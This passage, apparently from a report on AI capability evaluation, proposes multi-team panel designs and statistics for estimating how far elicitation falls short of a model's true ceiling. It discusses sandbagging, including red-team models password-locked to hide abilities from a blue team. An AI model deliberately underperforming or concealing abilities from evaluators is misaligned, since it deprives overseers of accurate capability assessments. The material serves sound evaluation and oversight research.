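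*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic experiment, run by UK AISI and others, in which the lock was in the weights. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password, and a blue team had to identify the locked ones. One of the two, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter model that imitated an 8-billion-parameter version.

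The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours on the models without being allowed to train them. Prompting improved Cedar less than it improved some harmless models, and the team reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In a second phase, the team fine-tuned Cedar on one correct demonstration per test, and Cedar then scored higher than it did with the password. Several teams restricted to prompting would probably have got roughly the small model's scores from Cedar, and their agreement would have wrongly suggested that Cedar could not score higher.

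Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Taylor and colleagues suggest it could arise in several ways: a capable model might conceal a dangerous ability for strategic reasons, a developer might train a model to deceive evaluators, or an attempt to remove knowledge might only suppress it. In the model of the scores, each of these adds to the shared shortfall, unless some teams have a method that overcomes the underperformance. The locked models show that such a shortfall can be very large, but they are not evidence that any deployed model has one.

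### How planted abilities differ from ordinary shortfalls

A password lock works like a switch. When Le and colleagues gradually changed the internal signal in one locked model, accuracy stayed at the locked level, rose steeply around a threshold and then levelled off. Teams working on such a model would tend to score near either the locked level or the full one. In ordinary elicitation, many separate choices can each gain or lose a few points, so the scores are closer to the smooth tail that α describes. Locked models are therefore a good test of whether an analyst allows for a shared shortfall, but a poor test of the formulas for the team shortfall.

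Planted abilities may also be easier to recover than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their models were trained specifically to do the task well when given the password, which may make the ability unusually prominent. In an experiment with very small models, locks built in from the start of training took two to four times as much data to undo as locks added afterwards.

Finally, the password score can understate the true ceiling because it leaves out what better tools or further training could add. Taylor and colleagues' other locked model, Oak, gained 13 points on hacking challenges with the password but about 35 from fine-tuning on a single demonstration. In noughts and crosses, one demonstration brought most models close to 100%, but only because the opponent always played the same moves, so the demonstration contained the answer. That score shouldn't be used as a ceiling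 either.

### A test with several blind teams

A brief search found no published experiment in which several teams worked blind on the same locked model and an analyst then estimated its ceiling from their scores. It was too brief to establish that none exists. Taylor and colleagues had a single blue team, whose task was to detect sandbagging. Petrov and Volkov's hacking contests had several teams but no known ceiling. A test could combine the two designs:

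1. The organisers prepare 20 models and a set of long tasks on which scaffolds matter. They hide different amounts of ability in different models and nothing in some, so that neither the teams nor the analyst can assume a large shortfall. They also vary the lock. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes locks made by prompting, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and circuit-breaking.
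2. For each model, the organisers measure a reference score with the password, a good scaffold and the same budget as the teams.
3. Eight teams work separately on each model. Four may only prompt and build scaffolds, and four may also fine-tune. The organisers run every finished agent several times on tasks that the teams have not seen.
4. An analyst who sees only the scores gives a best estimate of the ceiling and a 95% upper limit, first for the four prompting teams and then for all eight.
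5. The organisers reveal the reference score. If a team's average over fresh runs is higher, that average becomes the reference.

The best estimate can be scored by its error in points. For the upper limit, U, a suitable penalty against the reference score, C, is 0.95 × (C − U) if the limit is too low and 0.05 × (U − C) if it is too high. A limit 10 points too low gets a penalty of 9.5, and one 10 points too high gets 0.5. If the reference score is 70%, an analyst who always answered 100% would get a penalty of 1.5. The spread-based limits improve on the test's maximum score only if their average penalty is lower than that analyst's.

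Twenty models are enough to detect badly overconfident limits. If the limits had 95% coverage, four or more misses would occur less than 2% of the time. If coverage were only 70%, four or more would occur 89% of the time.

The main obstacle is the amount of labor required. Taylor and colleagues' blue team had 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 hours per model. At that rate, eight teams each working on 20 models would need 7,680 hours, about four years of one person's work. A trial with two or three models could not measure coverage, but it could still show whether the limit estimated from the prompting teams' scores falls far below what the fine-tuning teams achieve.

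## Choosing different teams so that their spread is informative

An organiser who picks the teams can make their scores more informative by requiring them to use different methods. If the teams then fail on different tasks, each method reveals some of what the others missed.

### When unlike methods fail on different tasks

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all teams come from one population, so a task that is hard for one team is hard for the others too. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed teams to use different methods. Suppose a team using method A fails task x with probability θ_A(x), and a team using method B fails it with probability θ_B(x). If one team of each kind works separately, the chance that both fail a randomly chosen task is

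P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if the same tasks tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if tasks that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a single method, the covariance becomes the variance of θ, as Eckhardt and Lee found, and cannot be negative. Salako and Strigini (2013) point out in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that two methods that each fail often could in theory never fail on the same task.

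The table gives an invented example. Scaffold teams do better on long tasks, which need good tools and memory. Teams that fine-tune the model on examples from the field do better on specialised tasks. Neither kind of team solves the remaining tasks.

| Task type | Share of test | Scaffold team fails | Fine-tuning team fails | Two scaffold teams both fail | One of each, both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
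| Long | 40% | 10% | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Specialised | 40% | 90% | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| Remaining | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole test | 100% | 60% | 60% | 53% | 27% |

If failures were independent, any two teams would both fail on the same 36% of the tasks. The covariance between two teams' failures is +0.17 for two scaffold teams and −0.09 for a scaffold team and a fine-tuning team. Adding a second scaffold team to the first would raise the union score, the share of tasks that at least one team solves, from 40% to 47%, while adding a fine-tuning team instead would raise it to 73%.

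Shared failures are also more informative when the methods differ. If two scaffold teams both fail a task, there is a 38% chance (20/52.8) that it is one of the remaining tasks. If a scaffold team and a fine-tuning team both fail it, the chance is 74% (20/27.2). Failure by two different methods is evidence against a limitation specific to one of them, but it doesn't rule out one they share, so the model might still solve some of the remaining tasks with a third method, such as web search.

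Salako and Strigini warn that using different methods does not alone justify expecting few shared failures. For example, in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) examined Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor programs in all 162 possible pairs with one program from each university. Only 36 pairs ever failed on the same input, but those pairs failed together so often that the average rate of joint failure was about 30 times what independence would have produced.

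### Requiring variety when the best method is unknown

An organiser could instead let the teams choose their own methods, hoping that experts will pick the best one. Popov and colleagues compared this policy with requiring different methods, for two-program systems that fail only if both programs fail.

The same calculation works for a panel of two teams. Say that a team misses if it scores more than 5 points below the ceiling, and let q_A and q_B be the chances of missing with the better method, A, and the worse one, B. If the organiser requires one team of each kind, the chance that both miss is q_A × q_B. If each team instead picks the better method with probability a, the chance is (a × q_A + (1 − a) × q_B)². Free choice is then better only if

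a > 1 / (1 + √(q_A/q_B)).

The right-hand side is always above ½, so mandated variety wins whenever teams choose no better than a coin toss would.

Suppose one method misses 20% of the time and another misses 80% of the time. If one team uses each method, both teams miss 16% of the time. Letting teams choose their own methods lowers that figure only if they pick the better one more than two thirds of the time. If they pick it 90% of the time, the chance that both miss falls to 7%, but if they pick the worse method 90% of the time, it rises to 55%. Requiring different methods therefore prevents a large possible increase in the chance that both teams miss, though it also rules out a smaller possible reduction.

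The case against free choice is stronger if both teams follow the same trend and always choose alike. Free choice is then better only when a is above 1/(1 + q_A/q_B), which is 80% in this example.

The argument holds only if the teams work independently, one success is enough, and the organiser is unsure which method is better. One success is enough for a panel's best score but not for its average. If the organiser knew that A was better, two teams using A would both miss only 4% of the time. Even then, a mixed pair might solve more tasks between them, which the calculation doesn't include.

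Popov and colleagues also examined programs that people had submitted for a contest problem, in C or Pascal. The two programs failed on at least one of the same inputs in 2.3% of pairs chosen without regard to language, compared with 1.6% of pairs with one program in each language. The improvement came from including more Pascal programs, which were faulty less often. When both programs were faulty, mixed pairs were more likely to fail together (76% against 60%). Requiring both languages therefore helped here by hedging between a better and a worse method, not by making the errors different.

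The kind of difference the organiser requires also matters. In *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) put separation between teams first. They broadly agree with the common view that differences in high-level design are worth more than differences in coding, though they found too little evidence for strong recommendations. For elicitation, this suggests that having some teams fine-tune the model would add more than having them write similar scaffolds in different programming languages.

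### A panel of twelve teams

A panel of twelve teams could have three groups of four. One group may change only the prompts, one may build scaffolds, and one may fine-tune the model but must use a standard scaffold. Within each group, two teams use one evaluation framework and two use another. The two teams in each pair use different coding assistants. Every team prepares its agent to run with two token budgets, for example 2 million and 50 million per task.

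The organiser should assign frameworks and assistants at random, so that the strongest teams do not all end up with the same one. Assigning methods at random is riskier, because a team that has never fine-tuned a model may score like a novice if assigned fine-tuning. It is better to choose each team's method at random from those the team can use competently.

The work would then proceed as follows:

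1. The organiser checks the tasks and the model, and registers the planned analysis.
2. Teams work separately on a set of tuning tasks.
3. They submit their agents, and the organiser runs each one three times at each budget on tasks that the teams have not seen. The organiser keeps the scores and logs secret.
4. The organiser collects all the teams' notes, code and logs from the tuning tasks and gives them to half of the teams, chosen by lot within each group. These teams may now combine methods. The other half continue alone for the same length of time.
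5. The organiser tests the revised agents on the same unseen tasks and publishes everything.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70% to 80% of a test's tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation, plus a handful for initial exploration. On a 500-task test, the final evaluation would have 100 to 150 tasks. The organiser can use these final tasks in both rounds only because the teams have seen neither the scores nor the logs from them.

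The organiser should also run some checks that evaluators would normally run themselves. The network advises comparing early results with the developer's reported scores to catch a badly served model. The organiser should do this before the teams start, so that the teams do not treat the published score as a target. After the agents are locked, the organiser must follow a single rule about which failures it may repair. METR's guidelines allow evaluators to correct spurious failures at test time, but not real ones.

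Teams cannot be completely isolated, since they read the same papers and need the same corrections to faulty tasks. Salako and Strigini show that any such common influence can make two teams' failures on a task dependent, even if the teams never communicate. A correction may still be worthwhile because it improves everyone's work, but answering one team's question can also spread a single way of thinking about the problem. The organiser should therefore announce corrections to all the teams without hinting at methods.

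Isolating teams can impede communication. Salako and Strigini, who regard isolation as a matter of degree, mention that the Boeing 777's developers decided against separately written application software for this reason. With the two rounds, teams stay separate while the organiser measures the spread and communicate afterwards.

Under UK AISI's elicitation protocol, researchers share positive and negative results to avoid duplicating work. This is sensible when the goal is the highest possible score, but groups that share results this way should count as one team in an estimate of headroom from the spread of scores.

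### What each comparison shows

The design separates several causes that a single list of scores would mix together:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Repeat runs of one agent | Noise |
| One agent at two token budgets | The effect of the budget on that agent |
| Teams with the same method | Team shortfalls, after allowing for frameworks and assistants |
| Averages of the three groups | Losses common to users of one method, relative to the other methods |
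| Teams with different frameworks or assistants | Losses due to those tools |
| Second-round gains with and without the pooled notes | Losses that another team already knew how to avoid |

The last comparison needs a control group because extra time alone may raise scores. If teams with the notes improve from 60% to 68% on average and the others improve from 60% to 63%, the notes added about 5 points. A gain from the notes close to zero would be harder to interpret, because the teams may have been near the ceiling, or none of them may have known what the others were missing.

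Twelve teams can reveal only large effects. If similar teams' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between the mean scores of two groups of four teams has a standard error of 3.5 points, and the difference between the two frameworks, with six teams each, has a standard error of 2.9 points. The comparison of token budgets is more precise because each agent serves as its own control.

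An analyst should apply the range estimator to each group separately, because each has its own reachable ceiling. Applying it to all twelve scores together would count differences caused by the prompting teams' restrictions as evidence of headroom. With only four scores per group, the separate estimates will be rough.

The analyst can use the solve matrix to check whether the methods complement each other. For any two teams, the analyst takes the share of tasks that both failed and subtracts the product of their individual failure rates. In the invented example, this would average 0.17 for pairs of scaffold teams and −0.09 for mixed pairs. If the average for mixed pairs were nearly as high as for scaffold pairs, the supposedly different methods would be failing on much the same tasks.

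### Why more tasks cannot replace more scaffolds

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (October 2026), Hardy, Azam and colleagues show how to divide effort between tasks and scaffolds. They analysed 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks to find out how well a benchmark's ranking of models generalises to other tasks and scaffolds.

For a single benchmark, they modelled the log-odds that an agent solves a task as

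average + task + model + scaffold + (task × model) + (task × scaffold) + (model × scaffold).

The last three terms are interactions. For example, the model × scaffold term is large if a scaffold helps some models much more than others. The analysis estimates how much each term varies. Let V_M be the variance between models, V_MT and V_MS the variances of the model × task and model × scaffold terms, and V_E the remaining variance. With t tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

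V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MS/s + V_E/(ts)).

Adding tasks shrinks the terms divided by t but does not change V_MS/s. Suppose V_M, V_MT and V_MS are all 1 and V_E is 3.3. With two scaffolds and 50 tasks, the reliability is 0.64. An unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.67, while two more scaffolds would raise it to 0.78.

Hardy and colleagues found the same pattern in nine benchmarks they analysed separately. Even adding infinitely many similar tasks would have improved reliability by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

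They also defined inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how far two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models when both use the same t tasks:

(V_M + V_MT/t) / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MS + V_E/t).

It ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. These figures are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

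This study ranked models and did not estimate ceilings, but its approach also suits a table of teams, methods and tasks. An elicitation panel has only one model, so the model terms disappear and methods and teams take their place. On a fixed test, with m methods, n teams per method and r runs per team, the variance of the panel's average score is

V_method/m + V_team/(mn) + V_noise/(mnr).

Suppose the standard deviations are 6 points between methods, 5 between teams using the same method and 1.5 between runs. If all twelve teams use one method, their average estimates the mean score across all the methods they might have used with a standard error of 6.2 points. With a hundred teams using that method, the error would still be 6.0, but with twelve teams spread over three methods it would fall to 3.8.

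Headroom depends on the best score, not the average, so these figures do not give the error of an estimated ceiling. The variance between methods is still useful, because if methods in the panel differ greatly, an untried method could also make a large difference, and the analyst should allow for a larger shared shortfall. However, three groups give only a crude estimate of that variance.

The study also supports publishing results task by task. Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84% probability that task × scaffold variance exceeds task × model variance. Changing the scaffold can therefore change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score.

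### Recruiting and paying the teams

Finding twelve teams may be harder than designing the panel. For its first hacking contest, Palisade invited nine start-ups that use AI for offensive security, expecting them to want the publicity. None accepted, and most did not reply. Petrov and Volkov suggest that these companies either had customers who needed no public proof or could show their credibility in other ways, such as bug-bounty rankings. Palisade also invited three research groups and two frontier AI labs, and one of each took part. The other three outside teams, including the developers of CAI, had approached Palisade themselves.

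Volunteers are unlikely to accept an assigned method for a $7,500 prize pool. At an assumed $100 an hour, CAI's 500 hours of development alone would have cost $50,000. If twelve one-person teams each worked 20 business days, first-round labour would cost about $190,000 at the same rate.

Testing adds to the cost. Two rounds with three runs at each of two budgets would require 18,000 attempts on a 125-task evaluation set. These would cost about $29,000 at $1.60 each, roughly the average for Hardy and colleagues' main data set, but attempts that use 50 million tokens could cost far more.

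With a limited budget, the organiser may have to choose between a few strong teams and a more varied group. Strong teams are better for raising the best score, but a weaker team with a different method can add more to the union score. In the invented example, suppose the fine-tuning team is less skilled and fails 30% of the specialised tasks instead of 10%. It scores only 32%, but together with a scaffold team it solves 66% of the test, compared with 47% for two scaffold teams.

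Littlewood and Strigini note that two weaker but more different development processes can in theory outperform two better ones, though they doubt anyone could recognise such a case in practice. A reasonable compromise is to require every team to beat a simple baseline agent on the tuning tasks, then choose a varied set from those that do.

Prizes that reward only the winner discourage variety, because they encourage every team to use the method that looks most likely to win. Teams that fall behind have little reason to continue, which widens the spread of scores. Such prizes also give teams a reason to withhold their best ideas when they are asked to share notes.

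A fixed fee for a documented effort, plus a bonus for the best team in each method group, would avoid much of this. The organiser could also offer, say, $60 per task, split equally among the teams that solve it, so a team that solves a task alone would get $60 and each of twelve successful teams would get $5. This would also reward lucky guesses and leaked answers, so the organiser should pay only for solutions that the agent repeats in a new run and that pass a check of the logs.

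### What to publish and what current rules require

For others to check an estimate of headroom, the organiser would need to publish:

- every team's score, including failed entries and withdrawals;
- the solve matrix for each run, with a record of later corrections;
- permitted and actual budgets for tokens, money and working hours;
- the exact model version and provider, along with each team's methods, scaffold, framework and coding assistant;
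- all repeat runs, and the analysis plan that the organiser registered beforehand.

For tests of dangerous abilities, the organiser can replace task names with codes and keep detailed methods confidential. An analyst can still use the codes to count shared failures and estimate how many unsolved tasks the model could solve.

The network's guidance already covers much of this for a single evaluator. It calls for full logs, repeat trials and records of the settings the evaluator tried and discarded, and it describes registering a study in advance as good practice. A panel would mainly add the comparison between separate teams.

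The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is stricter about resources than about the number of teams. It requires qualified evaluators with adequate computing power, engineering support and access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Under the code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. Developers can do without outside evaluators only if the model is similar to one already judged safe or if they cannot find any who are qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. Developers who cannot find qualified evaluators must take the added uncertainty into account. Palisade's experience with start-ups suggests that such searches could fail.

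None of these provisions requires several outside teams, different methods or a ban on exchanging information. The code suggests rerunning evaluations under varied conditions as one way to show that results are sound, but a single team could do that. The developer publishes only a summary, if one is necessary, and may remove sensitive details. Outsiders mostly have to compare descriptions of techniques, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) does for eight developers.

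According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code is voluntary but gives developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The 2026 amendments to the Act did not delay its requirements for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. A developer could adopt the panel design within the existing code. Under the code, developers should give evaluators past results where appropriate, but a panel's organiser would have to withhold these until the teams had submitted their agents.
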